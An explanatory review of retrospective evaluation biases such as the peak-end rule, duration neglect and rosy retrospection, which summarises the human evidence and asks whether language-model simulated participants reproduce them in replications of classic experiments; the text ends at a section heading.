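# Retrospective evaluation biases in language-model simulations of people

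## What are retrospective evaluation biases, and what is a simulated participant?

Retrospective evaluation biases are systematic differences between how an experience felt at the time and how a person judges it afterwards. People judge a past episode mostly by its most intense moment and its end, give little weight to how long it lasted, and often remember it as better than it felt. Psychologists found these patterns in human volunteers, and the question now is whether simulated participants show them too. A simulated participant is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives) that a researcher prompts or trains to answer as a person in a study would. Some researchers hope that simulated participants can stand in for people in studies that run for years, where much of the data comes from people's recollections.

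### Moments and memories

A moment rating is a report of how an experience feels while it is happening. A patient who holds up fingers to show the dentist how much the drilling hurts is giving moment ratings. A retrospective evaluation is one overall judgment of an experience after it has ended, such as the patient's answer when her partner asks that evening how the visit went.

Each kind of report corresponds to a different notion of value. Economists usually infer the utility of a thing from people's choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) returns to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's older sense of utility as pleasure and pain. Experienced utility, as used here, is the value of an episode computed from how each of its moments felt. (*Back to Bentham?* calls this "total utility" and uses "experienced utility" more broadly.) Remembered utility is the value a person assigns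 to the episode when looking back on it. The paper illustrates how far the two can differ with a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. The shock hurts every time, but he never remembers it, and the next morning he is indifferent between the toasters.

Some rule has to turn a string of moments into a value for the whole episode, and Kahneman and colleagues derive one from three assumptions. Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged. Improving a moment never makes the total worse. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after it. If *u*(*t*) is the feeling at time *t*, these assumptions hold exactly when the total ranks episodes by

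∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *v* is some function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral feeling. If the rating scale is good enough that equal steps mean equal differences in feeling, *v* drops out and the total is the area under the curve, or simply the sum when the ratings come at regular intervals. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, make the case for adding with a course of painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and the ninth has already agreed to add.

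The sum is a standard for judging memory only if someone has decided that felt quality is what counts. Kahneman and colleagues state this reservation early on. People may also care about other things in an episode, such as what it meant to them. We can therefore define a third quantity, the reflectively endorsed value, which is the value a person would assign after informed reflection on both the moments and the memory. It may differ from both of the other quantities.

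### The three biases

The peak-end rule is the finding that retrospective evaluations track the average of the most intense moment and the last one. A concert with a middling set, one superb song and a strong encore is remembered as a great night. What counts as the end depends partly on the person. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an experiment in which volunteers held several conversations with a new acquaintance. Those who believed the relationship was now over judged all of it much as they had felt during the final conversation. The judgments of those who expected to meet again showed no such link.

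Duration neglect is the finding that the length of an episode has little effect on how people evaluate it afterward. Two equally dull waits at an airport gate, one of two hours and one of four, may leave equally bad memories. The finding concerns the effect of length alone, so if the longer wait also grows more miserable as it goes on, the worse moments will make the memory worse. People may still remember how long an episode took, and they agree that duration matters when someone draws their attention to it. Fredrickson and Kahneman explain the neglect with the novelist Milan Kundera's image of memory taking photographs rather than films, since photographs have no running time.

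Rosy retrospection means remembering an event as better than it was rated while it happened. Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, followed people through a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving vacation and a three-week bicycle tour of California. In all three cases the travellers recalled the event more favourably than they had experienced it, and their evaluations improved within days. They had also expected the event to be better than they found it at the time.

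Rosy retrospection differs from the other two biases because it concerns how positive a memory is, while the peak-end rule concerns which moments determine that. The two can make opposite predictions. For example, if a good holiday ends with a night on an airport floor, the peak-end rule predicts a memory worse than the holiday's average moment, while rosy retrospection predicts a memory better than the holiday felt.

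### Two episodes of pain

A small calculation shows how the sum of a person's moment-by-moment ratings can differ from their remembered rating of the whole episode. Suppose a person rates pain from 0 to 10 every ten seconds. In episode A, the pain is 8 for six steps, or one minute. Episode B is the same minute followed by three more steps at 5. The two episodes follow the pattern of Kahneman's cold-water experiment, in which volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water. The third column below shows B with its milder steps moved to the front. Lower numbers are better throughout.

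| | Episode A | Episode B | B with the milder steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 48 | 63 | 63 |
| Peak-end score | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| Average pain | 8 | 7 | 7 |

A is clearly better on total pain, whatever the exact numbers, because B contains all the pain in A plus more. B has the better peak-end score, so a person who follows the rule will remember the longer episode more favorably and may choose to repeat it.

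But the plain average also favours B, by 7 to 8, so this comparison alone can't show whether someone who prefers B is weighting the peak and the end or averaging all nine steps equally. Putting the milder steps first separates the two rules, because the longer episode still ranks above A on the average but ties with it under the peak-end rule. The rules are harder to tell apart in real experiences. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* cites work by Cojuharenco and Ryvkin in which they coincide once people differ in how they feel the same moments and feelings carry over from one moment to the next.

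People can show a preference like this without having felt anything themselves. In another experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people read a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged the episode as a whole. They reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 less aversive than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The average rating is only slightly lower for the longer series, 4.75 instead of 5, while the peak-end score drops from 8 to 6. These judges worked from a written record of someone else's experience, as a simulated participant usually does.

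### Kinds of simulated participant

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of simulation as producing data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. Methods for doing this differ mainly in what the model is given.

The simplest way to simulate a participant is with a persona prompt. The model reads a line or a short paragraph such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", then the question that a human participant would see, and answers with a choice, a number on a scale, or some text. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) calls a model in this role a "synthetic user". You can't tell much about an individual from a few demographic facts. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations with 1,052 American adults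 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. Simulations using demographic prompts matched the person's own answer 60.4% of the time, while always giving the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%.

A digital twin is a simulated participant built from one real person's data and compared with that person's answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that a researcher can combine twins into any group but cannot break a generic persona down into individuals. The model also reads much more text for a twin than for a generic persona. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, and then asked the twin and the person the same new questions. Park and colleagues used the transcript of a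 two-hour interview, the person's survey answers, or both.

How much extra material about a person improves a simulation depends on the measure of fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation's answers match the person's. Park and colleagues raised the match from 60.4% to 72.8% by using the interview and survey together. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time. Peng and colleagues scored closeness instead of exact matches. A twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. On that measure, full twins averaged 0.748, personas with only demographics averaged 0.746, and random answers averaged 0.629. The correlation between twins and people, which measures how well the twins reproduce who scores higher than whom, was about 0.20. Kinzinger and Hartmann,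 whose twins answered held-out questions from the same German survey that supplied their data, reached 0.59 with their best design.

This spread probably arises because a rich personal record helps when the new question is close to something the person has already talked about. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new material. Park and colleagues also found no gain from richer data when the task was an economic game with real money. Judging an unfamiliar episode of pain or pleasure is probably more like those harder cases than like an attitude survey.

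Other researchers change the model itself. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychological experiments in plain words, with more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people, and fine-tuned an open language model on them (continued its training on this material). The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the description of an experiment and the choices so far. It can also simulate a whole experiment if its own choices are fed back in. One motive for such training is that post-training, the usual process for turning a raw text predictor into a helpful commercial assistant, seems to make models less human-like. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports this effect across model families and sizes, and also finds that Centaur came closer to human behaviour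 on tasks absent from its training.

A generative agent is a simulated person that acts over simulated time, keeps a written memory and retrieves entries from it. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put twenty-five of them in a small virtual town. Each started with one paragraph about its job and relationships. At every step, the language model receives the agent's current situation and some of its memories, and returns an action, a line of conversation or, if a researcher is interviewing the agent, an answer.

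For a study of how people judge the past, these designs differ most in where the past comes from. A persona prompt doesn't supply one, so the researcher has to write the episode into the prompt, and the model has all of it in its context when it answers. A twin has a real person's past, but mostly as answers that person gave looking back. A generative agent has a past produced by the simulation, and its answer depends on which memory entries it retrieves.

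### Longitudinal studies and the wish to simulate them

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over months or years. The German Socio-Economic Panel, the source of Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins, has run for 41 years and interviewed more than 28,000 people in 2023. Because the measurements come in order, a researcher can see whether a supposed cause preceded its effect. *Retention strategies in longitudinal cohort studies* describes this as the method's main advantage.

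A yearly panel survey relies on people's memories of the months between interviews. Experience sampling instead collects repeated reports, called moment ratings, during daily life. In the trial reported in *Putting a Hold on the Downward Spiral of Paranoia*, participants wore a wristwatch that beeped at an unpredictable moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks a day, for six days. At each beep they rated their current emotions and thoughts on seven-point scales, for up to 60 reports per person. Other studies collect ratings at fixed hours or after a particular kind of event. If a study also asks participants at the end of the week how the week was, researchers can compare that answer with the moment ratings, as all three biases require.

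All this burdens participants. Beeps interrupt their day, tired participants answer carelessly, and thinking about one's emotions several times a day may change them, as *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* notes. People also drop out of long studies. *Attrition and generalizability in longitudinal studies* (Gustavson, von Soest and colleagues, 2012) examined a Norwegian study that enrolled 913 mothers of toddlers in 1993. Fifteen years later, 56% had dropped out. If those who leave differ from those who stay, the results no longer describe the original group.

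A language model does not drop out of a study, and it answers quickly, at low cost, and as often as a researcher likes. Peng and colleagues add that it can go through harmful scenarios to which nobody could ethically expose a person. The larger attraction is access to processes that take months or years. A laboratory can have two strangers talk a few times, but it cannot reproduce ten years of friendship or the months in which a beginner learns an instrument.

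Simulation also permits comparisons that are impossible with real people. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) makes four copies of each of 2,500 invented people. The copies receive either a psychological intervention or a sham one, at age 6 or at age 18, and the simulation then follows all 10,000 through decades of life. This gives perfect control only if the four copies remain the same person apart from the effects of the intervention. *The Illusion of Intervention* gives a reason to doubt that they do. Two simulated users with identical personas can become different people when they meet different conditions, because the model infers from the condition what sort of person would be in it. A copy that reports a happier life may therefore have benefited from the intervention, or may have become someone who is easier to please.

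Researchers' interest has nonetheless moved from asking simulated people one-off questions towards following them over time. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) lists longitudinal studies, along with opinion surveys and behavioural experiments, among the areas that simulation could transform but has not, because even the best models still don't simulate people faithfully enough.

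## How strong are these biases in people?

Judging whether simulated participants share these biases requires knowing how large the biases are in people and when they don't occur. The peak-end rule has exceptions, so a simulation that always followed it would also be unlike people.

### Cold water and short films

The best-known demonstration is the cold-water experiment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still painful. They rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Later they chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it involved more total pain.

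The moment-by-moment discomfort ratings suggest why most students chose the longer trial. After 60 seconds, discomfort was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by an average of 2.65 points during the longer trial's extra 30 seconds. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief from the warmer water, only five chose the longer trial. The preference therefore depends on a less painful ending, and a simulated participant whose pain does not ease should not show it.

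Most students knew which trial had lasted longer. Their choices correlated 0.80 with their later judgments of which trial had caused more discomfort, and only 0.16 with those of which was longer. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people have information about duration but don't use it.

The experiment was small, but a repetition without moment ratings gave a similar result, with 24 of 37 participants choosing the longer trial. Across both, 46 of 69 participants (two-thirds) chose it, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 77%. A simulation in which every participant chose the longer trial would miss the third who did not.

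As with episodes A and B, a plain average fits these choices as well as the peak-end rule does. Fredrickson and Kahneman collected more detailed data by showing 32 students twelve short, plotless films, six pleasant (such as penguins diving off a glacier) and six unpleasant (such as an amputation). Every film had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each film. The students used a slider to report their feelings from second to second, then rated each film as a whole when it ended.

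The students' overall ratings closely followed the peak and the end, and hardly depended on length. Length correlated slightly (0.25) with the ratings of unpleasant films, because those films felt worse the longer they went on. When Fredrickson and Kahneman held the peak and the end constant, the correlation with length was −0.02 for unpleasant films and 0.06 for pleasant ones. Students rated the long version of a film about a puppy slightly lower than the short version, although they had enjoyed the long version almost to its last seconds.

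The end mattered less than the name "peak-end rule" suggests. For the unpleasant films, the final ten seconds barely improved the prediction once the peak was known. The average feeling over the whole film didn't improve it either, probably because Fredrickson and Kahneman had picked films during which feelings changed little, so the peak, end and average were nearly the same.

In a second experiment, 96 other students watched the same films and ranked them at the end of the session. Half knew they would have to rank the films and could form their judgments while watching. The rest had to rank them from memory. For the unpleasant films, length correlated 0.24 with the rankings of the students who knew in advance and 0.12 with those of the students who did not, so length counted for less when people relied on memory.

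### Painful medical procedures

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and judged the total afterwards. Their judgments correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

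Kahneman and colleagues report that the doctor and nurse at each colonoscopy also estimated the patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. Their estimates followed the worst and final moments too, and had no relation to the length of the procedure.

These studies show what predicts memory, but testing whether a better ending causes a better memory requires changing only the ending. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman did this in a randomised trial of 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than the earlier part of the procedure. Average pain in the final minutes was 1.7 out of 10 for these patients and 2.5 for the others. Afterwards, they rated the whole procedure 4.4 on a ten-point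 scale of discomfort, while the others rated it 4.9.

The observed drop of 0.5 in "total discomfort" is about a fifth of a standard deviation. This effect is real but small, which is a reason for caution about the striking result with cold water. It is also close to what the peak-end rule predicts. Peak pain was almost the same in the two groups, 8.0 and 8.1, so the change at the end lowers the peak-end score by 0.45, from 5.3 to 4.85. Average pain over the whole procedure fell by only 0.2, which is further from the observed drop. The comparison is rough, because patients rated pain during the procedure and "total discomfort" after it.

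The trial is a weaker test of duration neglect because the modified procedure took only about a minute longer on average, as the added period was short and procedures varied so much in length. The variation between patients is more informative, and the length of the procedure correlated only 0.10 with their ratings afterwards. Most patients had received a sedative, which might have blurred their sense of time, but the correlation was 0.01 among those who had not.

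The table sets these correlations beside those from the films.

| Correlation with the later evaluation | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films | Colonoscopy trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most intense moment | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Average of all moments | not reported | not reported | 0.56 |
| Length | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The film correlations compare six judgments by the same person, whereas the colonoscopy correlations compare different people, who may use a pain scale in different ways. The lower figures for colonoscopy therefore need not mean that the bias is weaker in patients. Researchers should score a simulation against the kind of correlation that matches its design.

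Patients' memories of colonoscopy were also somewhat related to whether they returned for another. Over about five years, 64% of those who had ranked it as the least bad of eight unpleasant experiences came back, compared with 45% of those who had ranked it worst. The effect of the milder ending itself was less certain. Return rates were 53% with it and 48% without it, a difference that was statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history and findings.

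### Peak and end, or simply the average?

In the colonoscopy trial, average pain predicted memory better than either the peak or the end did alone. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from the wider literature and found that the overall average predicted people's retrospective evaluations about as well as the peak-end measure did. The peak-end measure had a correlation of 0.58 with those evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which means it accounts for about a third of the variation in how people judge their experiences. The first moment, the least intense moment, the trend and the variability all predicted evaluations less well, and duration had essentially no effect.

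The meta-analysis strongly supports duration neglect, and it strongly supports the peak-end rule as a predictor of what people will say. It gives much less support to the idea that people consult only two moments, because the peak-end rule and a plain average make very similar predictions for real experiences. Experiments that change only the ending are more informative, but their interpretation is also disputed. Tully and Meyvis (2016) argue in *Questioning the End Effect* that endings do not inherently receive extra weight.

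Whether pain is rising or falling may also matter. In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) gave volunteers heat pain in one experiment and pressure pain in another, varying how the intensity rose and fell. Their evaluations depended mainly on the final intensity and on the trend during the second half. In the cold-water experiment, the pain at the end of the long trial was both milder and easing, so either feature could have made that trial more attractive.

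*Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares continuous and retrospective ratings of city sounds over a much larger number of short episodes, using 1,782 trials from 33 listeners. In each trial, a listener watched and heard a London street for 30 seconds while moving a cursor to show how pleasant and how eventful it seemed. Straight afterwards, the listener rated the scene on eight adjectives, such as "calm" and "chaotic", and a standard formula converted those ratings to the same two dimensions.

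The average rating over all 30 seconds came closest to the retrospective ratings, with a standardised error of 0.902, compared with 0.932 for the last ten seconds, 0.940 for the middle ten and 1.032 for the first ten. This favours averaging only slightly. Listeners' ratings changed little after the opening seconds, so the end of a trial was much like the rest of it, and the comparison did not include the most intense moment.

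The study is more useful for showing how closely any two such measures can agree. Even seconds after the episode, listeners' retrospective and moment ratings disagreed in 30% of trials on whether the street was pleasant or unpleasant, or on whether it was eventful or uneventful. Part of this disagreement comes from asking the question in two different ways. A simulated participant whose retrospective evaluation matched its moment ratings perfectly would be more consistent than these listeners were.

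Hou and colleagues also describe earlier work with simulated three-minute walks through a city. Average pleasantness again explained most of the overall judgment. Trends and recent moments explained some of the rest when the experimenters had composed the sequence of sounds, but not when people experienced natural scenes. Peak-end effects may therefore look larger in the laboratory partly because researchers build episodes with distinct peaks and endings.

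### Judging from numbers or from a graph

The closest human comparison for a simulated participant that reads about an episode is Varey and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, in which people evaluated episodes from a stranger's discomfort ratings. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes. According to Fredrickson and Kahneman, an equal weighting of the peak and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in the evaluations, and duration for only 3% more. This fit is far closer than any found for lived experience, probably because everyone saw the same few numbers and had little other information.

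Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration Neglect by Numbers—and Its Elimination by Graphs*, found that people neglected duration when they saw an episode as a series of numbers, but not when they saw it as a graph. This may be because a graph shows duration as the width of the curve, while a reader of numbers has to count the entries. A language model that reads a list of ratings should therefore be compared with the people who saw numbers, and one that reads an image of a graph with the people who saw graphs. In the second case, the model should give weight to duration.

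Study design can also make length more noticeable, for example when each person judges both long and short episodes instead of only one. Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to affect people's judgments when an episode is much longer or shorter than they thought it would be.

Mixed experiences are another exception. Li and Lapate (2022) showed 60 students sequences of four to seven very short clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and asked how each sequence had made them feel overall. The students showed a peak-end effect, driven by the unpleasant moments, but they did not neglect duration. Those who remembered the unpleasant clips as taking up more of the sequence than they had also gave more distorted evaluations. Such errors were larger in people prone to negative emotion. Because people can show a peak-end effect without neglecting duration, the two biases require separate tests.

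### Gifts, ordinary days and holidays

Most of the evidence for the peak-end rule comes from unpleasant episodes. In a small experiment by Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008), children who received a chocolate bar and then bubblegum at Halloween were less happy than children who received only the chocolate bar, which suggested that the rule also applies to presents. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, tried to replicate this in three experiments with a total of 988 people.

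The three experiments did not show that adding a less appealing item to a good one lowers satisfaction. In the largest experiment, people who received a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, and those who received a Mars bar followed by a lollipop rated theirs at 5.76. People who received only a lollipop gave a rating of 4.53, so the lollipop was less appealing, but adding it did not lower satisfaction. In the experiment with toys, older children were somewhat less satisfied with a good toy and a dull one than with the good toy alone (5.50 against 6.04), but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all three experiments, the data were about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

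This is good evidence about small gifts but weaker evidence about memory, because participants gave their ratings immediately, before eating the sweets, and the event had almost no duration. Mah and Bernstein suggest that people may be able to judge something so simple without a shortcut. They also note that earlier studies found peak-end effects for some longer pleasant experiences, including study sessions and pieces of music.

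Results from daily life are mixed. Scharbert and colleagues (2025) note that some earlier studies of well-being found an effect of only the peak or only the end, and others found no effect of either after controlling for the average of all the momentary ratings. In their own data from 1,889 people, the effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether the "peak" and the "end" meant a single report, a whole day or a whole week. Anyone who simulates a week of someone's life has to make the same choices, which could affect whether they find the bias.

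People seem to judge a whole day mainly by its average feeling. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes a study in which participants from three national samples reconstructed the previous day episode by episode. The average feeling, weighted by episode length, best predicted how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. An ordinary day has no agreed ending like the withdrawal of a medical instrument, and the feelings during it are usually less intense.

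The peak-end rule also fits longer events less well. Mah and Bernstein cite work by Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) that found little or no peak-end effect in memories of holidays. Many moments in a holiday could count as the worst, and its end can be hard to define because the flight home may not feel like part of it.

The peak-end rule also weakens with delay. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the peak and the end predict evaluations well soon after an event but less well later, with the change occurring somewhere between three and seven weeks. After that, people seem to rely more on general knowledge, such as the belief that beach holidays are relaxing, than on particular moments. In Redelmeier and Kahneman's first colonoscopy study, the peak and the end still predicted patients' judgments after a month, which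 is within that range. So no single weight for the peak and the end can serve as the human benchmark at every delay.

### Rosy retrospection and fading feelings

There is less evidence for rosy retrospection, and it concerns different events. Mitchell and colleagues found that travellers thought less of their trips while on them than they did before or afterwards. The researchers linked this dip to distractions, disappointments and a less positive view of oneself during the trip, all of which had little influence on evaluations a few days later. A simulated traveller who is enthusiastic before, during and after the trip does not reproduce this pattern.

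People had chosen these holidays and outings and wanted to enjoy them, so the result may not apply to other experiences. Memory for pain seems to be different, at least when people recall it on the same day. In the colonoscopy trial, patients who had the usual procedure gave an average moment rating of 3.7 and a retrospective rating of 4.9. The two scales asked about slightly different things, but the ratings give no sign that patients remembered the procedure as milder than it was.

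Walker, Skowronski and Thompson (2003), in *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!*, review studies of a related bias, called the fading affect bias. People recorded events from their lives and how they felt, and later reported how they felt when they recalled them. Both pleasant and unpleasant feelings weakened with time, but the unpleasant ones faded more.

The fading of a feeling differs slightly from rosy retrospection, because a person can stop feeling bad about an event and still judge it negatively. For example, a woman may clearly remember that her driving test was dreadful but laugh as she tells the story. A study of simulated participants should ask about the evaluation and the feeling separately, since "How was it?" and "How does it feel to think about it now?" can have different answers.

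### Whole lives

Most of the evidence for periods of many years comes from judgments about imaginary people. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked participants to evaluate fictitious lives. According to Mah and Bernstein, participants preferred a very happy life that ended early to the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less happy. Diener and colleagues named this the "James Dean effect", after the film star who died at 24. Participants also rated miserable lives as better when five somewhat less miserable years were added.

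These judgments follow the peak-end pattern, and they are mistakes if happiness is measured by adding up moments. However, participants were judging a short description from outside, not remembering an experience, and they may have been thinking about what makes a good story as much as about happiness. A language model can do the same task with the same text, so the experiment is easy to repeat, but it is not very informative about how a simulated person would look back on decades of simulated life.

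A proper test would record how people felt over several years and then ask them to evaluate the whole period. None of the experiments described above did this. The cold-water trials lasted a minute or so, the longest colonoscopy a little over an hour, and the bicycle tour three weeks. Diary studies of fading feelings cover longer intervals, but they follow memories of single events. Claims about how people weigh the peak, the end and the length of a ten-year marriage or a slow recovery from illness are therefore mostly extrapolations. This is a problem for replacing longitudinal studies with simulations, because the human benchmark is weakest for the periods that would be most useful to simulate.

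### The patterns to match

For shorter experiences, a simulation can be compared with people on the following patterns. The first three rest on the firmest evidence.

- Duration has little effect on evaluations of an episode whose feelings stay much the same, or that people read as a series of numbers. It should start to matter when they see a graph, when pleasant and unpleasant moments alternate, or when something draws attention to length.
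- The peak and the end together correlate with evaluations at roughly 0.6, and the average of all moments does about as well.
- A milder ending improves the memory of a painful procedure slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the colonoscopy trial.
- About two-thirds of people choose the longer cold-water trial, and the preference disappears among those who feel no relief at the end.
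- The peak-end effect is weak or absent for small gifts, ordinary days and holidays, and it declines over several weeks.
- People rate a holiday lower while they are on it than they do beforehand or a few days later. This pattern comes from a few groups of travellers.
- Unpleasant feelings about past events fade more than pleasant ones.

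## Do simulated participants reproduce classic bias experiments?

Researchers have run many of the classic experiments on judgment and choice with simulated participants. The results are the closest evidence on how these participants might judge past experiences. Simulated participants usually reproduce the direction of a published effect, but the effects tend to be too large and the answers vary too little. Some of the best-known biases disappear or reverse.

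### The first simulations

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave OpenAI's GPT models the opening of a written record of an experiment and let them continue it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The prompt described an offer to a named player, such as Ms. Huang, and ended with "Ms. Huang decides to". Across 10,000 pairs of names, text-davinci-002, the largest model in this test, accepted nearly all offers of $5 or more and few of $1 or less, much as people do. The smaller models accepted good and bad offers at about the same rate.

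The same model also reproduced Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers believed were real. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants.

Newer models did worse on a simpler task, simulating people who guess quantities. When many people guess a quantity, their errors tend to cancel out, so the median guess is often close to the truth. Reproducing this requires participants who guess wrong, but most participants simulated with text-davinci-003 gave exactly the right answer to all ten general-knowledge questions, including the melting point of aluminium. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, which Aher and colleagues call "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspect that it comes from training models to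 be truthful.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed using language models as economists use their idealised rational agent, by giving them preferences and information, putting them in a situation and seeing what they do. The first draft used GPT-3, but a February 2026 revision uses dozens of newer models and moves the GPT-3 results to an appendix. In one experiment, a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, which 82% of people in the original survey called unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian. The left-leaning personas always called the increase unfair, while the conservative and libertarian ones were more accepting. To check that GPT-4 wasn't only repeating a published result, they translated the question into ten languages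 and changed the goods and the occasion, and the pattern held. But for about half of the combinations of persona and price, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times.

Another experiment tested status quo bias, the preference for whichever option a question presents as the current arrangement. Simulated participants had to divide a federal budget between highway safety and car safety, and different versions of the question presented each possible division as the current one. Some models strongly favoured the current division, while others barely did. So even this one experiment gives no general answer to whether language models have this bias.

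Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found identical answers on a larger scale. They took 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, and ran each about 1,000 times on GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). In six of them, nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question, which left no variation to analyse. One of these was the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In the other eight, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original results, while the human replications had reproduced four.

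Some of GPT-3.5's effects were far outside the human range. People tend to see a $45 scarf, which is expensive for a scarf, as a more generous gift than a $55 coat, which is cheap for a coat. This "less-is-better" effect was 0.78 standard deviations among the people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. People also think a teacher is slightly more likely to call on them when they haven't prepared for class, but GPT-3.5 showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. Near-unanimous answers in a simulation can also come from the order of the options. On a question about political views, 99.6% of runs chose a conservative answer, but 99.3% chose a liberal one when the researchers reversed the order.

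### A random sample of experiments

Those early tests covered famous experiments, many of which were probably described in the models' training data. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used a broader sample of 156 experiments from 50 articles selected at random from recent issues of five psychology and management journals. In every experiment, participants read a scenario and responded to it. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 one condition at a time and simulated as many participants as the original experiment had.

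Cui and colleagues counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and went in the same direction as in people. A main effect is the effect of one factor on its own. An interaction means the effect of one factor depends on another.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Interactions reproduced | 46% | 62% | 63% |
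| Significant main effect where people showed none | 68% | 80% | 83% |
| Average effect size, as a multiple of people's | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Difference between conditions, compared with people | +147% | +271% | +234% |
| Spread of answers, compared with people | −45% | −52% | −44% |

The models thus reproduced most main effects, and effects that were larger in people tended to be larger in the simulations too, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Cui and colleagues suggest that models might give less noisy data than people, because they don't get tired or distracted, and so might detect real effects that noise had hidden in the human studies. The last two rows of the table suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Less noise would reduce the spread of answers without changing the difference between conditions, but in GPT-4's answers that difference more than doubled.

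The third row matters most for anyone hoping to learn something new about people from a simulation. GPT-4 produced a significant difference for 68% of the main effects that people had not shown. Its rate across all main effects was 81%, which implies about 85% for those that people had shown. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people have a certain bias, a significant difference in GPT-4's answers should therefore raise that to only about 56%. This figure is rough because the direction of the difference adds some information and some of the human studies may have missed real effects.

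GPT-4 reproduced 42% of main effects in studies that involved race and 77% in studies that did not, while Claude showed no clear difference. Cui and colleagues found no significant sign that the models did better on older, freely available or highly cited articles, a pattern that might suggest they were repeating published results. GPT-4's rate was 75% for studies from before 2022 and 68% for later ones.

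### Sixteen biases in digital twins

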